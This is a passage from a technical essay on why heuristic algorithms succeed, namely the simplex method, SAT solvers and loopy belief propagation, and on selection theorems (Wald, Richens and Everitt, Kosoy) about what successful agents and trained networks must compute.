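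Bach and Huiberts (2025) note in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* that theorists have found exponentially slow examples for almost every major pivot rule. Yet in practice the number of moves grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem. Dantzig reported that problems with fewer than 50 constraints usually took fewer than one and a half moves per constraint, and rarely three.

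In 1979 Khachiyan proved that a different algorithm, the *ellipsoid method*, solves every linear program in polynomial time. It starts with an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) large enough to contain the solution, and tests the point at the centre. If that point breaks a constraint, so does every point in one half of the ellipsoid. The method discards that half and fits a smaller ellipsoid around the rest. The new ellipsoid is only slightly smaller, with about 99% of the old volume in 50 dimensions. The proof relies on this steady shrinkage, but the method needs a great many steps because each one reduces the volume so little.

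*Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms* (Spielman and Teng, 2008) reports that the ellipsoid method has never been competitive with the simplex method in practice. Anyone choosing between them in 1979 based on worst-case guarantees would have picked the slower one. But an algorithm with a good worst-case guarantee can also be fast. Karmarkar's 1984 interior-point method runs in polynomial time, like the ellipsoid method, and versions of it are about as fast as the simplex method and sometimes faster.

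### Why the simplex method is usually fast

Theorists first studied random problems, and in the 1970s and 1980s Borgwardt and others proved that the simplex method is fast on average for several kinds of random linear program. But a linear program full of random numbers looks nothing like one for a factory's production plan, so these results gave little assurance that the method would solve the factory's problem quickly.

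Spielman and Teng proposed a compromise in 2001, which they called *smoothed analysis*. An adversary first picks the worst problem available. Small random errors then shift all its numbers, and the theorist works out the average running time over those errors. If T(x) is the running time on input x, the smoothed running time is

max over x of E[ T(x + σ‖x‖g) ]

Here g is random noise, ‖x‖ measures how large the input's numbers are, σ sets the size of the noise relative to them, and E means the average over the noise. When σ is 0, the formula gives the ordinary worst case. When σ is so large that the noise swamps the input, it gives the average over random problems. A shorter survey, also called *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, compares the calculation to blurring a graph of the running time, then measuring the highest peak that remains. If an algorithm is slow only on a few isolated inputs,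 the blurring flattens those peaks.

They applied this to a pivot rule that follows the problem's shadow. A light shining on a many-sided solid casts a shadow that is a polygon. The rule moves along the edge of such a polygon from corner to corner, so it makes at most as many moves as the shadow has corners. A shadow of limited size can have a huge number of corners only if they are extremely close together. Random noise tends to move the corners apart, so fewer fit.

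Spielman and Teng's bound was polynomial, but far too large to predict actual running times. For d variables and n constraints, it grows like n⁸⁶d⁵⁵/σ³⁰. With 10 variables and 20 constraints, n⁸⁶d⁵⁵ is about 10¹⁶⁷, although the shape defined by the constraints cannot have more than 184,756 corners. The proof did show that exponential running times depend on coincidences in the numbers that small random changes usually remove.

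Later work greatly reduced the bound. The main term in Bach and Huiberts's bound grows like d^(11/4)(log n)^(7/4)/√σ. Halving the noise multiplies this term by only 1.4, compared with about a billion for Spielman and Teng's bound. Much of the improvement comes from letting the algorithm choose a random direction for the shadow, whereas earlier proofs had to get all their randomness from noise in the data. Bach and Huiberts also constructed problems on which every simplex method needs a number of moves that grows like 1/√σ, apart from logarithmic factors, so nobody can improve the bound's dependence on σ much further.

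Even a tight theorem may describe problems unlike those people solve in practice. Bach, Black and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* that in most practical linear programs, fewer than 0.1% of the numbers in the constraints are nonzero. A bakery's limit on oven time, for example, doesn't involve its delivery vans, so the vans get a zero in that constraint. Smoothed analysis adds noise to the zeros too, which makes every constraint involve every variable. If the noise is added only to the nonzero numbers, a well-known pivot rule still takes exponentially many steps on the Klee–Minty cube. Smoothed analysis also gives better guarantees when the data are noisier, whereas software manuals tell users to enter their numbers as precisely as they can.

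Bach and colleagues therefore started from the software that people use. They read the code of two open-source solvers and the manuals of two commercial ones, and interviewed developers. They found that solvers commonly make tiny random changes to a problem deliberately. These changes are usually about as large as the errors the solver tolerates, around 0.000001. Textbooks recommend them to stop the method from stalling, and developers knew from experience that larger changes often made it faster, but nobody had a theoretical explanation. Bach and colleagues proved that randomly changing only the limits, which leaves all the zeros in place, guarantees a polynomial number of moves on average if the problem is sensibly scaled.

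This explanation is better because a user can check its assumptions, but it is incomplete. The bound grows like d^1.5, while the number of moves in practice grows almost in proportion to d. The bound also suggests that making the tolerance a hundred times larger could make the method ten times faster, but nobody has reported an effect of that size. The proof again uses the shadow rule, which practitioners seldom choose. They mostly prefer the steepest edge rule, which theorists lack adequate tools to analyze. Theory now explains why the simplex method rarely takes exponentially long, but a planner with a new problem still has to run the software to find out how long it will take.

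### SAT solvers and the clauses they learn

Satisfiability, the puzzle about true-or-false clauses that makes neural networks hard to verify, is NP-complete. But programs called *SAT solvers* routinely handle practical problems with millions of variables and clauses, as Samar, Vinyals and Ganesh (2026) note in *An Exponential Separation between Deterministic CDCL and DPLL Solvers*.

Suppose someone is planning a dinner. Anna will come only if Ben and Carl both come, but Ben and Carl refuse to meet. As clauses, this becomes:

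- not Anna, or Ben
- not Anna, or Carl
- not Ben, or not Carl

A solver might decide to hold the dinner outdoors, serve fish, and then invite Anna. The first two clauses force it to invite Ben and Carl as well, which breaks the last clause. An older type of solver, DPLL, goes back and tries the dinner without Anna. If it later moves the dinner indoors, it may invite Anna again and run into the same conflict. With 20 unrelated yes-or-no decisions ahead of Anna, this could happen about a million times.

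A *conflict-driven clause learning* (CDCL) solver works out which decisions caused the conflict. The garden and the fish did not contribute to it, so the solver adds the clause "not Anna" to its list and does not invite her again.

The new clause follows from the old ones by *resolution*, a rule of logic that combines "B or x" with "C or not x" to give "B or C". Combining "not Anna, or Ben" with "not Ben, or not Carl" gives "not Anna, or not Carl". Combining this with "not Anna, or Carl" gives "not Anna". A solver derives all its new clauses this way. If the problem has no solution, the solver eventually derives a contradiction, and the steps leading to it form a proof that a separate program can check.

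The connection with resolution lets theorists prove limits on every solver of this type. *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Potential of Clause Learning* (2011) shows that when a solver refutes a formula with n variables, the formula has a resolution refutation at most n times as long as the solver's proof. So if a formula has no short resolution refutation, no conflict-driven solver can refute it quickly, however good its decisions are.

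Haken found such formulas in *The intractability of resolution* (1985), about a decade before conflict-driven solvers appeared. They encode the *pigeonhole principle*: n pigeons cannot fit into n − 1 boxes if each needs its own. For 20 pigeons and 19 boxes, the formula needs only 380 variables, one for each pigeon-box pair. A person sees the contradiction immediately by counting. Resolution has no counting step, and Haken proved that the length of its shortest proof grows faster than any polynomial in n.

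Conflict-driven solvers fail on these formulas, as the theorem predicts. They solve far larger industrial formulas, so size is not the cause. Haken also reported that *extended resolution*, which lets a proof introduce new variables as abbreviations, has short proofs of the same formulas. Theory therefore predicted and explained a class of failures, and identified a stronger kind of reasoning that avoids them.

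### Why SAT solvers succeed

Conversely, theorists have proved that whenever a short resolution proof exists, a conflict-driven solver could find one of comparable length if it always made the best decisions. In this sense the solvers and resolution are equally powerful. But no real solver makes perfect decisions, and Samar and colleagues cite a proof that no deterministic algorithm can always find short resolution proofs quickly unless all NP-complete problems have efficient algorithms. Random decisions are enough when every clause in the proof can be short, according to *Clause-Learning Algorithms with Many Restarts and Bounded-Width Resolution* (2014).

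Practical solvers use a heuristic such as VSIDS, which gives every variable a score, to choose which variable to decide on next. In one version, each variable in a newly learned clause gains a point, and after every conflict the solver multiplies the old scores by a *decay factor* below 1. The solver then decides on the variable with the highest score. This simple rule is hard to analyse because every decision affects which clause the solver learns next.

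Samar and colleagues followed the whole process for one family of formulas. Each formula claims that n things stand in an order but that none of them comes first, which is impossible. DPLL solvers need exponential time to refute these formulas, but Samar and colleagues proved that a conflict-driven solver needs only polynomial time if its decay factor is at most ½.

With a decay factor of ½, a variable in the newest clause scores at least 1, while any other variable scores at most ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on, which stays below 1 however many earlier clauses contained it. The solver therefore has to deal with the newest clause first, which makes its path predictable enough to prove what it will learn. Earlier experiments had found a similar sensitivity to the decay factor in a solver called Glucose, which coped well with these formulas at 0.6 but not at 0.95.

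As far as Samar and colleagues know, this is the first polynomial bound for a solver that makes no random or ideal choices. However, the formulas are artificial, and the solver restarts after every conflict and never deletes a clause. The theorem also doesn't cover a decay factor of 0.6, although Glucose succeeded with it.

The success of SAT solvers on industrial formulas is much harder to explain. Ganesh and Vardi (2020) called their chapter on the subject *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of SAT Solvers*. Buss says in *(Un)Reasonable (In)Effectiveness* that nobody has a good understanding of why the solvers do so well.

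Researchers mostly assume that industrial formulas have hidden structure that solvers exploit. Szeider (2022) distinguishes measures of structure that guarantee a fast solution from measures that only correlate with one. A *backdoor*, for example, is a set of variables that, once fixed, leave an easy problem. Given a backdoor of 10 variables, a solver has to try at most 1,024 combinations of values. But Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh (2026), in *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers*, report that industrial formulas often have large backdoors, and that backdoor size is a poor predictor of how long a solver takes.

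Most industrial formulas have community structure, meaning that their variables fall into clusters with few links between them. Several studies have found that solvers tend to be faster when the clusters are more distinct, but strong counterexamples show that clusters alone cannot explain the speed. Singh and colleagues conclude that no existing measure both describes real formulas and guarantees short proofs.

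Singh and colleagues propose a new measure, the *proofdoor*, to do both for at least some formulas. It divides a formula into chunks that a solver can work through in order, carrying a short summary from each chunk to the next. Adding two long numbers by hand is similar, because after finishing the units column, one needs to remember only the digit written down and the carry. They prove that a formula has a short resolution proof if its chunks have a simple enough structure, its summaries are short, and each line of a summary depends on only a few lines of the one before. They then show that these conditions hold for a real verification task, checking that a circuit for adding floating-point numbers gives the same result for x + y as for y + x.

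For some related circuit problems, dividing the problem into chunks in a natural-looking way makes the summaries exponentially long, even though another division keeps them short. Deciding whether a suitable proofdoor exists is NP-hard in general. The theorem also assumes a solver that makes ideal decisions. So for this task, theory has established that a short proof exists, but not that an ordinary solver will find it.

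### Belief propagation on graphs with loops

*Belief propagation* combines evidence about many uncertain facts. It represents each fact as a node in a network and links facts that directly affect each other. Each node repeatedly sends every neighbour a message that summarises its own evidence and the messages from its other neighbours. If the network has no loops, each piece of evidence can reach a node by only one route, and the resulting probabilities are exact.

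Engineers then applied the same rules to networks with loops, where that proof no longer holds, and often got excellent results. *Belief Optimization for Binary Networks* (2013) gives the example of turbo decoding, a well-known way to recover data from noisy signals. Researchers found that it was equivalent to belief propagation on a suitable network with loops. Nobody had proved that the final probabilities in such networks would be close to the true ones, or even that the messages would stop changing.

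Suppose Maria sees evidence that makes the odds 4 to 1 that a local shop has closed. She tells Tom, Tom tells Lena, and Lena tells Maria. If Maria mistakes Lena's report for independent evidence, she multiplies its 4 to 1 by her own and gets 16 to 1, even though there is no new evidence.

In the actual algorithm, messages go both ways round the loop and continue to circulate. If everybody passed on the report with complete confidence, the odds would grow without limit. Suppose instead that the model gives each pair of neighbours nine times as much weight for agreeing as for disagreeing. A report then weakens a little each time somebody passes it on: the difference between the probabilities of "closed" and "open" shrinks to 0.8 of its previous size. Let r be the odds that eventually come back to Maria from each side. Three people pass on the report in each circuit, so r must satisfy

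(r − 1)/(r + 1) = 0.8³ × (4r − 1)/(4r + 1)

The solution is about 2.43. Maria multiplies her own 4 by the 2.43 from Tom and the 2.43 from Lena, and gets odds of about 24 to 1. The correct odds are still 4 to 1, because neither Tom nor Lena has any evidence. The algorithm has settled and picked the more likely possibility, but it gives that possibility a probability of 96% instead of 80%.

In 2000 Jonathan Yedidia, William Freeman and Yair Weiss explained what loopy belief propagation has found when it settles. Their explanation uses *free energy*, a quantity from physics. Suppose the model gives each combination x of facts a weight w(x), and b(x) is somebody's guess at the probability of that combination. The free energy of the guess is

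F(b) = sum over x of b(x) log[ b(x)/w(x) ]

It is lowest when the guess is exactly right. But every extra yes-or-no fact doubles the number of combinations, so nobody can compute this sum directly for a large network.

The *Bethe free energy* avoids the sum by using only the probabilities of single nodes and neighbouring pairs. For three facts in a chain, a to b to c, this loses nothing, because

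P(a, b, c) = P(a, b) × P(b, c) / P(b)

The middle fact appears in both pairs, so the formula divides by its probability once to remove the duplicate. Any network without loops has a similar formula. The Bethe approximation uses the same kind of formula for a network with loops, where the result may not describe any consistent set of probabilities.

Yedidia, Freeman and Weiss proved that belief propagation's messages can stop changing only at a *stationary point* of the Bethe free energy, where it is level in every permitted direction, like the bottom of a valley or the top of a mountain pass. *Understanding the Behavior of Belief Propagation* (2022) describes a one-to-one match between these stationary points and the points where the messages stop changing. It also notes that the algorithm doesn't use gradient descent, although its updates often lower the Bethe free energy.

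This result shows which approximation the algorithm makes, but not how accurate it will be. *Loop Calculus for Non-Binary Alphabets using Concepts from Information Geometry* (2013) explains that when the graph has no loops, the Bethe free energy has a single lowest point, which gives the exact answer. With loops, the messages may never settle, and if they do, they may not have reached the lowest point.

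Researchers could nevertheless use the explanation to design better algorithms. Yedidia and his colleagues' generalised version works with larger groups of nodes, which can make the approximation more accurate. *Belief Optimization for Binary Networks* minimises the Bethe free energy directly, so it doesn't depend on the messages settling, but the approximation error remains. Maria's loop has only one stationary point, so minimising the Bethe free energy there would still give 24 to 1.

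### What the explanations depend on

All three explanations came after the heuristics had succeeded, sometimes long after. Spielman and Teng's result appeared 54 years after Dantzig introduced the simplex method. In *Boolean Satisfiability*, Vardi lists four roles for theory: clarifying concepts, suggesting limits, explaining experimental findings and suggesting new experimental possibilities. He gives an example of each of the first three but puts only question marks beside the fourth. The newer versions of belief propagation are a modest example of the fourth role.

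Theory has generally been more exact about how these heuristics fail than about why they succeed. Klee and Minty calculated exactly how many steps the simplex method takes on their worst-case example, and Haken's theorem applies to conflict-driven solvers however they make their decisions. The explanations of success need further assumptions about typical inputs, such as that a linear program is well scaled or that a circuit divides into manageable chunks. A user with an unfamiliar kind of problem has to check those assumptions again.

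These are cases in which theorists made progress, so they are weak evidence of how often an effective heuristic will turn out to have an explanation. The theorists also knew what every step of these methods was for, but nobody knows what every step of a trained neural network's computation is for.

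## The optimistic case that success forces a heuristic to resemble the rigorous algorithm

A trained network's success may reveal something about it, even when nobody can follow its steps. Suppose a system succeeds in many different environments. The optimistic argument is that if a theorem shows that every system that succeeds so widely has some property P, then this one has P too, even though it came from gradient descent rather than deliberate design. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has a research programme on such results, which he calls *selection theorems*.

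How much the argument helps a designer depends on P. Suppose two taxi drivers in the same town always take the shortest route. One works out each route from a street map, while the other has no map but has memorised the route between every pair of addresses. The drivers produce the same outputs and hold much the same information, but they go through almost entirely different steps. Their information is similar because a passenger could draw most of the map by asking the memoriser for enough routes.

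An effective heuristic could be "qualitatively the same" as a rigorous algorithm in its outputs, information or internal steps. Matching steps would be the most useful, since an analysis of the rigorous algorithm would then apply to the heuristic step by step, but the available theorems establish something weaker.

### Wald's complete class theorem

The oldest of these results comes from the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s. One decision rule *dominates* another if it does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. A rule is *Bayesian* if it gives the lowest average loss for some prior. Wald proved that, under certain conditions, every rule that no other rule dominates is either Bayesian or a limit of Bayesian rules.

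For example, a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient, using a test that is right 80% of the time. The loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one.

| Rule | Average loss if the patient is sick | Average loss if the patient is healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the test | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Always treat | 0 | 1 |
| Never treat | 1 | 0 |
| Do the opposite of the test | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Following the test dominates doing the opposite. No rule dominates any of the other three, so by Wald's theorem each of them must be best for some prior. Let p be the doctor's prior probability that the patient is sick. The expected loss is 1 − p for always treating, p for never treating, and 0.2 for following the test. Following the test is best when p is between 0.2 and 0.8, always treating is best when p is higher, and never treating is best when p is lower.

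This works whenever there are finitely many states, and a graph of the two-state case shows why. Each rule is a point whose coordinates are its losses in the two states. A doctor can also choose between rules by tossing a coin, which fills in the lines between the points and gives a shape without dents. A rule that nothing dominates lies on the lower-left edge of this shape, so a straight line can touch the shape there without cutting into it. The slope of that line gives the weights of the prior. With infinitely many states, the prior may exist only as a limit. For example, the average of several measurements of a length is the limit of Bayesian estimates with increasingly flat priors.

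The theorem concerns only outputs. A nurse who follows the test behaves like a Bayesian without multiplying two probabilities. Her behaviour doesn't reveal her prior either, since every p from 0.2 to 0.8 leads to the same decisions. The doctor who treats everybody without looking at the test also counts as Bayesian, which suggests that being Bayesian in this sense is only a weak reason to favour a decision rule.

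The premise is also hard to satisfy. The greedy packing rule works very well on small parcels but fails the premise, because the repaired version never does worse and sometimes does better. Most useful heuristics probably have some such flaw. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* raises a more basic difficulty. A Bayesian rule does well on average over many possible universes, but people observe only one, so it isn't clear why an algorithm that does well in this universe should be the best one for any sensible prior.

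### What a system must learn to cope with change

A system that has operated in only one environment might have succeeded by memorising it. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) therefore ask what a system must have learned if it still does well after someone changes its environment.

Suppose a program chooses each night whether a market stall will sell umbrellas or sunglasses the next day. It scores 1 if the choice suits the weather and 0 otherwise. Low air pressure brings rain and also moves the needle of a barometer, so in ordinary conditions the program can do well by learning that rain follows a low reading. If somebody then jams the needle at "low" and tells the program so, a program that has learned only the correlation will keep choosing umbrellas, even in a drought. To do well, it has to treat the needle's position as an effect of the pressure,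 not a cause of the rain.

A *causal model* records this kind of knowledge as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, together with the probability of each effect given its causes. An *intervention* changes a variable from outside, as the person who jammed the needle did. Richens and Everitt consider a system that knows which intervention applies and makes the best possible decisions under a huge range of them, including random mixtures. They prove that, in almost all environments, the system's decisions determine the complete causal model of everything that affects its score.

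The proof looks for the points at which the system switches from one decision to another. Suppose the chance of rain is 30%, so the program chooses sunglasses. Now tell it that, with probability p, somebody will seed the clouds and make rain certain. The chance of rain becomes

p + 0.3 × (1 − p)

This passes one half when p is 2/7, or about 0.29, and the best decision changes to umbrellas. An observer who doesn't know the chance of rain can find this switching point and work backwards to get 30%. Repeating the procedure with the air pressure fixed at high and then at low gives the chance of rain in each case. Fixing the barometer's reading doesn't change the chance of rain, so there is no arrow from the barometer to the rain.

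Richens and Everitt also cover systems that are slightly worse than optimal. If the program may lose up to 0.02 points a day, it can switch anywhere between p = 0.271 and p = 0.300. The observer's estimate of the chance of rain will then be between 28.6% and 31.4%. Allowing twice the regret roughly doubles the error, and Richens and Everitt prove that, in general, the error grows in proportion to regret when regret is small. An observer may still miss weak causal links. Conversely, anybody with an approximately correct causal model can use it to find decisions with low regret.

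"Almost all" leaves out finely balanced cases. For example, a variable might affect the spread of the score but not its average, in which case no decision would depend on it.

This theorem shows more than Wald's does, because it establishes that a sufficiently adaptable system holds the same information as a causal model. But the premise is very strong. No engineer can test a system under every mixture of interventions, and a system that does well on a few hundred changes may still fail on the next one. The theorem also assumes that the system's decisions don't alter the environment that determines its score, which is reasonable for a program that predicts the weather but not for one that drives a car.

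### What a system must learn to reach distant goals

A later theorem covers systems whose actions do change their environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent which can reach sufficiently complicated goals must have learned to predict its environment. By contrast, Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that an agent could behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses, without any internal representation.

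Richens and colleagues assume an environment with a finite number of states, which the agent can observe fully. The probability of moving from one state to another after each action stays the same over time, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, so there are no traps. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as "reach the workshop, then pick up the spanner", or a choice between several sequences. Their example is a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

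Two numbers describe how competent the agent is. It can handle goals up to depth n, and on each of them its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability of some transition, the agent's choices determine an estimate of P whose error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose a door opens on half of all pushes, so P is 0.5. For an agent that does as well as possible (δ = 0) on goals up to depth 51, the limit on the error is √(0.5/50), or 0.1, so the probability estimated from its choices is between 0.4 and 0.6. If the agent achieves only half the best possible success rate, the limit rises to 0.14. With goals up to depth 5,001, the limit is 0.01 for the perfect agent and 0.1 for an agent with only 1% of the best possible success rate. Even an agent that nearly always fails must therefore have learned a good deal if it can achieve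 that 1% on long enough tasks.

The proof extracts these estimates by giving the agent either-or goals. In a simplified version, before pushing the door 50 times, the agent must press one of two buttons. One commits it to the door opening at most k times, and the other to the door opening more than k times. A competent agent commits to whichever is more likely. If it changes buttons when k reaches about 25, the door must open on roughly half of all pushes. This method doesn't require the agent to state a probability or anyone to examine its internal workings.

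For a perfect agent, the limit is √2 times the standard error of an estimate made by watching the door for n − 1 pushes. This is a worst-case figure. When δ is very small and n is large, the error shrinks faster, in proportion to δ/√n plus a term of order 1/n.

The theorem is weakest for rare events. If the door opens on only one push in 100, the error limit for the perfect agent at depth 51 is 0.02, which is twice the probability. The agent's choices would then be consistent with a door that never opens. A designer who worries about rare accidents can't infer from the theorem that a capable agent represents them.

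We learn even less from goals that an agent must reach in a single action. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of a perfectly short-sighted agent place no useful limits on the transition probabilities. An agent that picks the action most likely to open the door immediately might be choosing a 90% chance over an 80% chance, or a 2% chance over a 1% chance.

The full theorem requires competence on every goal up to depth n, though the proof uses only a small subset of them. In experiments, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate models from agents that clearly violated this requirement. The average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to reach deeper goals. Two 2026 papers continue this work. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* relaxes the assumption that the agent sees everything, and *What Capable Agents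 Must Know* presents selection theorems for decisions under uncertainty.

### What it means for an agent to contain a model

The word "contain" in the paper's title means only that the agent holds the same information as a world model. The taxi driver without a map contains a map in this sense. The theorem does not establish that the agent consults a model when it acts, because the procedure for extracting the model uses only the agent's choices and would work equally well on an enormous list of memorised responses.

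The stronger conclusion is plausible because there can be too many routes to memorise. In a town with 1,000 addresses, the memoriser needs 999,000 routes. If any of 100 roads may be closed on a given day, there are about 10³⁰ possible combinations of closures, each with its own list of routes. No memory could hold them all, so a driver who copes with every combination must work out routes from something more compact.

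A neural network is similar, since it has few weights compared with the number of situations it can handle. But this argument is informal, and a network could store and use the same facts in many ways. Only experiments on the networks themselves can show which one a network has learned. We also can't infer an agent's goals from these theorems, just as the driver's map doesn't determine where the driver wants to go.

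### Kosoy's claim about vanishing regret

In the comments on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Kosoy claims that every reasonable algorithm for learning from rewards has vanishing regret for some natural prior. This claim is broader than these theorems. The regret is Bayesian, meaning it is averaged over the environments in the prior, and it vanishes as the agent looks further ahead.

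A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, sets how far ahead an agent looks by making each point count γ times as much as a point one step earlier. An agent with γ = 0.99 looks roughly 100 steps ahead, and one with γ = 0.999 roughly 1,000. Kosoy's claim concerns the limit as γ approaches 1.

The machine with two buttons illustrates this requirement. The agent loses half a point on average from the first press. Spread over its horizon, that is 0.5 × (1 − γ) points per step, or 0.005 when γ is 0.99 and 0.0005 when γ is 0.999, so the regret per step approaches zero as γ approaches 1. A program that always presses the left button loses half a point per step on average, however far ahead it looks.

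Byrnes had objected that many learning algorithms, such as deep Q-learning, don't look Bayesian at all. Kosoy replied that a bound on Bayesian regret is a useful requirement for these algorithms, and that she was making no strong claims about what they do. Ordinary Q-learning, which learns from experience how valuable each action is in each state, certainly satisfies such a bound. Nobody can prove much about the deep version, because nobody understands deep learning well enough. Kosoy's claim covers far more systems than the world-model theorems do, but it concerns only how well those systems perform.

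Kosoy includes deep reinforcement learning in the claim, although its prior is still unknown. As a lead, she cites work by Allen-Zhu and colleagues, who showed that a three-layer network can learn anything that a similar network with sufficiently smooth units can express. Their result concerns learning from a fixed set of data, which is easier than learning to act because the learner's choices don't affect which data it receives next.

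### Whether "some natural prior" excludes anything

If any prior were allowed, Kosoy's claim would be almost trivial. The program that always presses the left button has no regret relative to a prior under which the left button is certain to give the reward. Likewise, the doctor who ignores the test is acting optimally relative to a prior under which every patient is certain to be sick.

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) cites a similar result by Leike and Hutter, that an ideal Bayesian agent with a sufficiently bad prior can follow an arbitrarily bad policy. Choosing the utility function freely causes the same problem because, as *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* notes, any policy is optimal for a utility function that rewards following exactly that policy.

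The word "natural" must therefore exclude some priors. A prior that gives weight to both buttons is enough to exclude the stubborn program, because the program's regret under that prior never vanishes. As the prior covers more environments, fewer programs can satisfy the claim, so the claim becomes more informative.

But the prior has to leave out pairs of environments like the machine whose wrong button disables both buttons, or the choice between "heaven" and "hell" in *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (2016). Theorists usually do this by assuming that there are no traps, or that the agent can start again after a mistake, as Kosoy (2019) observes in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*. *Dimensional regret without resets* proves its bound under an especially strict condition, that no action can ever reduce the long-term value available to the agent, which a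 world with cliffs violates.

Traps also limit what a fast heuristic can do. *Computational complexity of RL with traps* reports that finding even an approximately optimal policy is NP-hard when traps are possible, including when every hypothesis is deterministic. Unless P = NP, no efficient heuristic can match the ideal Bayesian agent on every problem of this kind, and some of the failures will involve irreversible mistakes.

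Among environments without traps, the exact weights in the prior matter surprisingly little. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) explains that a wrong prior multiplies an agent's regret by a factor that depends on how far its weights are from the right ones. Suppose an agent gives the left button a 90% chance of being the one that pays, when the true chance is 50%. It presses left first and expects to lose 0.1 points, but it loses 0.5 points on average, five times as much. The right button's true chance of 0.5 is also five times the 0.1 weight the agent gave it. A fixed factor like this doesn't stop regret from vanishing over a long enough time. The guarantee fails only if the agent gives no weight to something that can happen.

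This helps Kosoy, because a theorist needn't find exactly the right prior. It also shows that a guarantee in the limit may mean little in practice. If the agent's real environment is one of 2³⁰⁰ equally weighted hypotheses, the factor could be about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives an example in which even the best agent is this slow. A machine gives a reward only after the agent types a password, and it gives no hints along the way. If the password is 300 bits long, the agent needs about 10⁹⁰ attempts on average. There are no traps, and the regret does vanish in the limit, but this takes far too long to be useful.

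The word "reasonable" has a similar problem. In Kosoy's comment, an algorithm counts as reasonable only if its regret vanishes, so the claim is partly a definition. A company could still build a profitable system that is unreasonable by this standard. The claim would become a prediction about a particular network if somebody named the prior and proved how quickly the regret falls. Until then, it is better understood as a research proposal.

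The prior also has to work in a world more complicated than any hypothesis the agent can compute. Kosoy tries to handle this with hypotheses that allow a set of probabilities, but the general guarantees that theorists can currently prove for such agents are weak, according to *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*.

### Whether intelligence has a simple core

Kosoy is confident that a suitable prior exists partly because she thinks intelligence has a simple core. Her evidence is that humans succeed far outside the environment that shaped the brain. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* interprets this success as a hint that human intelligence has something like a *frequentist guarantee*, which means that a learner approaches the best behaviour in every environment of some broad class, not merely on average across the class. Such a guarantee would answer the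 worry about having only one universe, because it would apply to whichever environment in the class turned out to be real.

The moon landing is weak evidence against the rival view that intelligence consists of many broadly useful innovations, since people with enough of these innovations would also have reached the moon. The examples of human success are also selective, because people tend to work on problems they can solve. They also use writing, instruments and mathematics to turn hard problems into ones that suit their brains.

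The brain looks untidy, and evolution built it by trial and error, but a simple algorithm could still be at work beneath layers of older mechanisms. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* describes two camps. Supporters of evolved modularity see the brain as a messy set of specialised mechanisms in which learning plays a limited role. Supporters of a universal learner point to Mountcastle's discovery that the cortex has a simple and uniform architecture.

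In Open Philanthropy's *A lightly-edited email conversation between Adam Marblestone* (2016), Holden Karnofsky put a cautious version of the second view to Marblestone. He understood the state of neuroscience to be consistent with a brain that uses a small number of basic algorithms for most important tasks. This is weak support for the view, because the same evidence might also be consistent with a brain that uses many algorithms.

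The world-model theorems hold whether or not intelligence has a simple core. They apply to any agent that meets their conditions, so a collection of a thousand tricks that can reach distant goals must hold the same information as a simple algorithm that can. A simple core would also be a reason to expect a heuristic and a rigorous algorithm to work through similar steps. If there are only a few ways to be broadly intelligent, a heuristic found by search has probably hit on one of them, and a theorist who understands that method understands something about the heuristic. But two equally successful systems could rely on different tricks if there are a thousand useful ones.

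Byrnes objects to steps of this kind in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*. A simple Bayesian algorithm keeps a list of hypotheses and adjusts the weight of each one after every observation, without making plans. Byrnes expects that a system that invents concepts would also plan its own thinking, for example by setting a subgoal of studying a branch of mathematics that might help someone design a microscope. He thinks such a system would need to learn by trial and error which of its own thoughts are worth pursuing. It could predict as well as an ideal Bayesian while planning internally in ways the Bayesian algorithm does not.

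Kosoy agrees that the system would have to learn which thoughts to pursue, and says she is trying to formalise this in a setting she calls Turing reinforcement learning. She denies that this invalidates her approach. In her view, planning with the wrong aims can also arise in the Bayesian picture, when one of the hypotheses is malign. But if she still has to extend her theory to cover how a system directs its own thinking, then there is not yet a finished rigorous algorithm for a heuristic to resemble in this part of intelligence.

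## What trained networks have been found to compute

For some small problems, a rigorous algorithm exists, so researchers can train a network on the same problem and compare its outputs, the information it holds, or the steps it goes through with those of the algorithm. Most of these networks are far smaller than a commercial language model, because people can compute the exact answer only for simple problems.

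### Networks that predict like an ideal Bayesian

Suppose a bent coin is equally likely to have any bias before any tosses are seen. After h heads in n tosses, the exact Bayesian probability that the next toss will be heads is (h + 1)/(n + 2). After two heads and one tail, for example, it is 3/5. A Bayesian predictor only has to remember how many heads and how many tails have come up.

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, trained small networks on 14 problems of this kind. In ten, the network predicted what would come next, and in the other four it chose between a machine's two buttons, whose average payoffs were unknown. The networks were LSTMs with layers of 32 or 256 units. An LSTM reads a sequence one item at a time and carries memory forward. Each training episode lasted 20 steps and used a newly drawn coin or machine, so a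 network could not do well by learning about one coin. After training, the networks behaved almost exactly like the Bayesian algorithm, and runs that started from different random weights all converged to this behavior.

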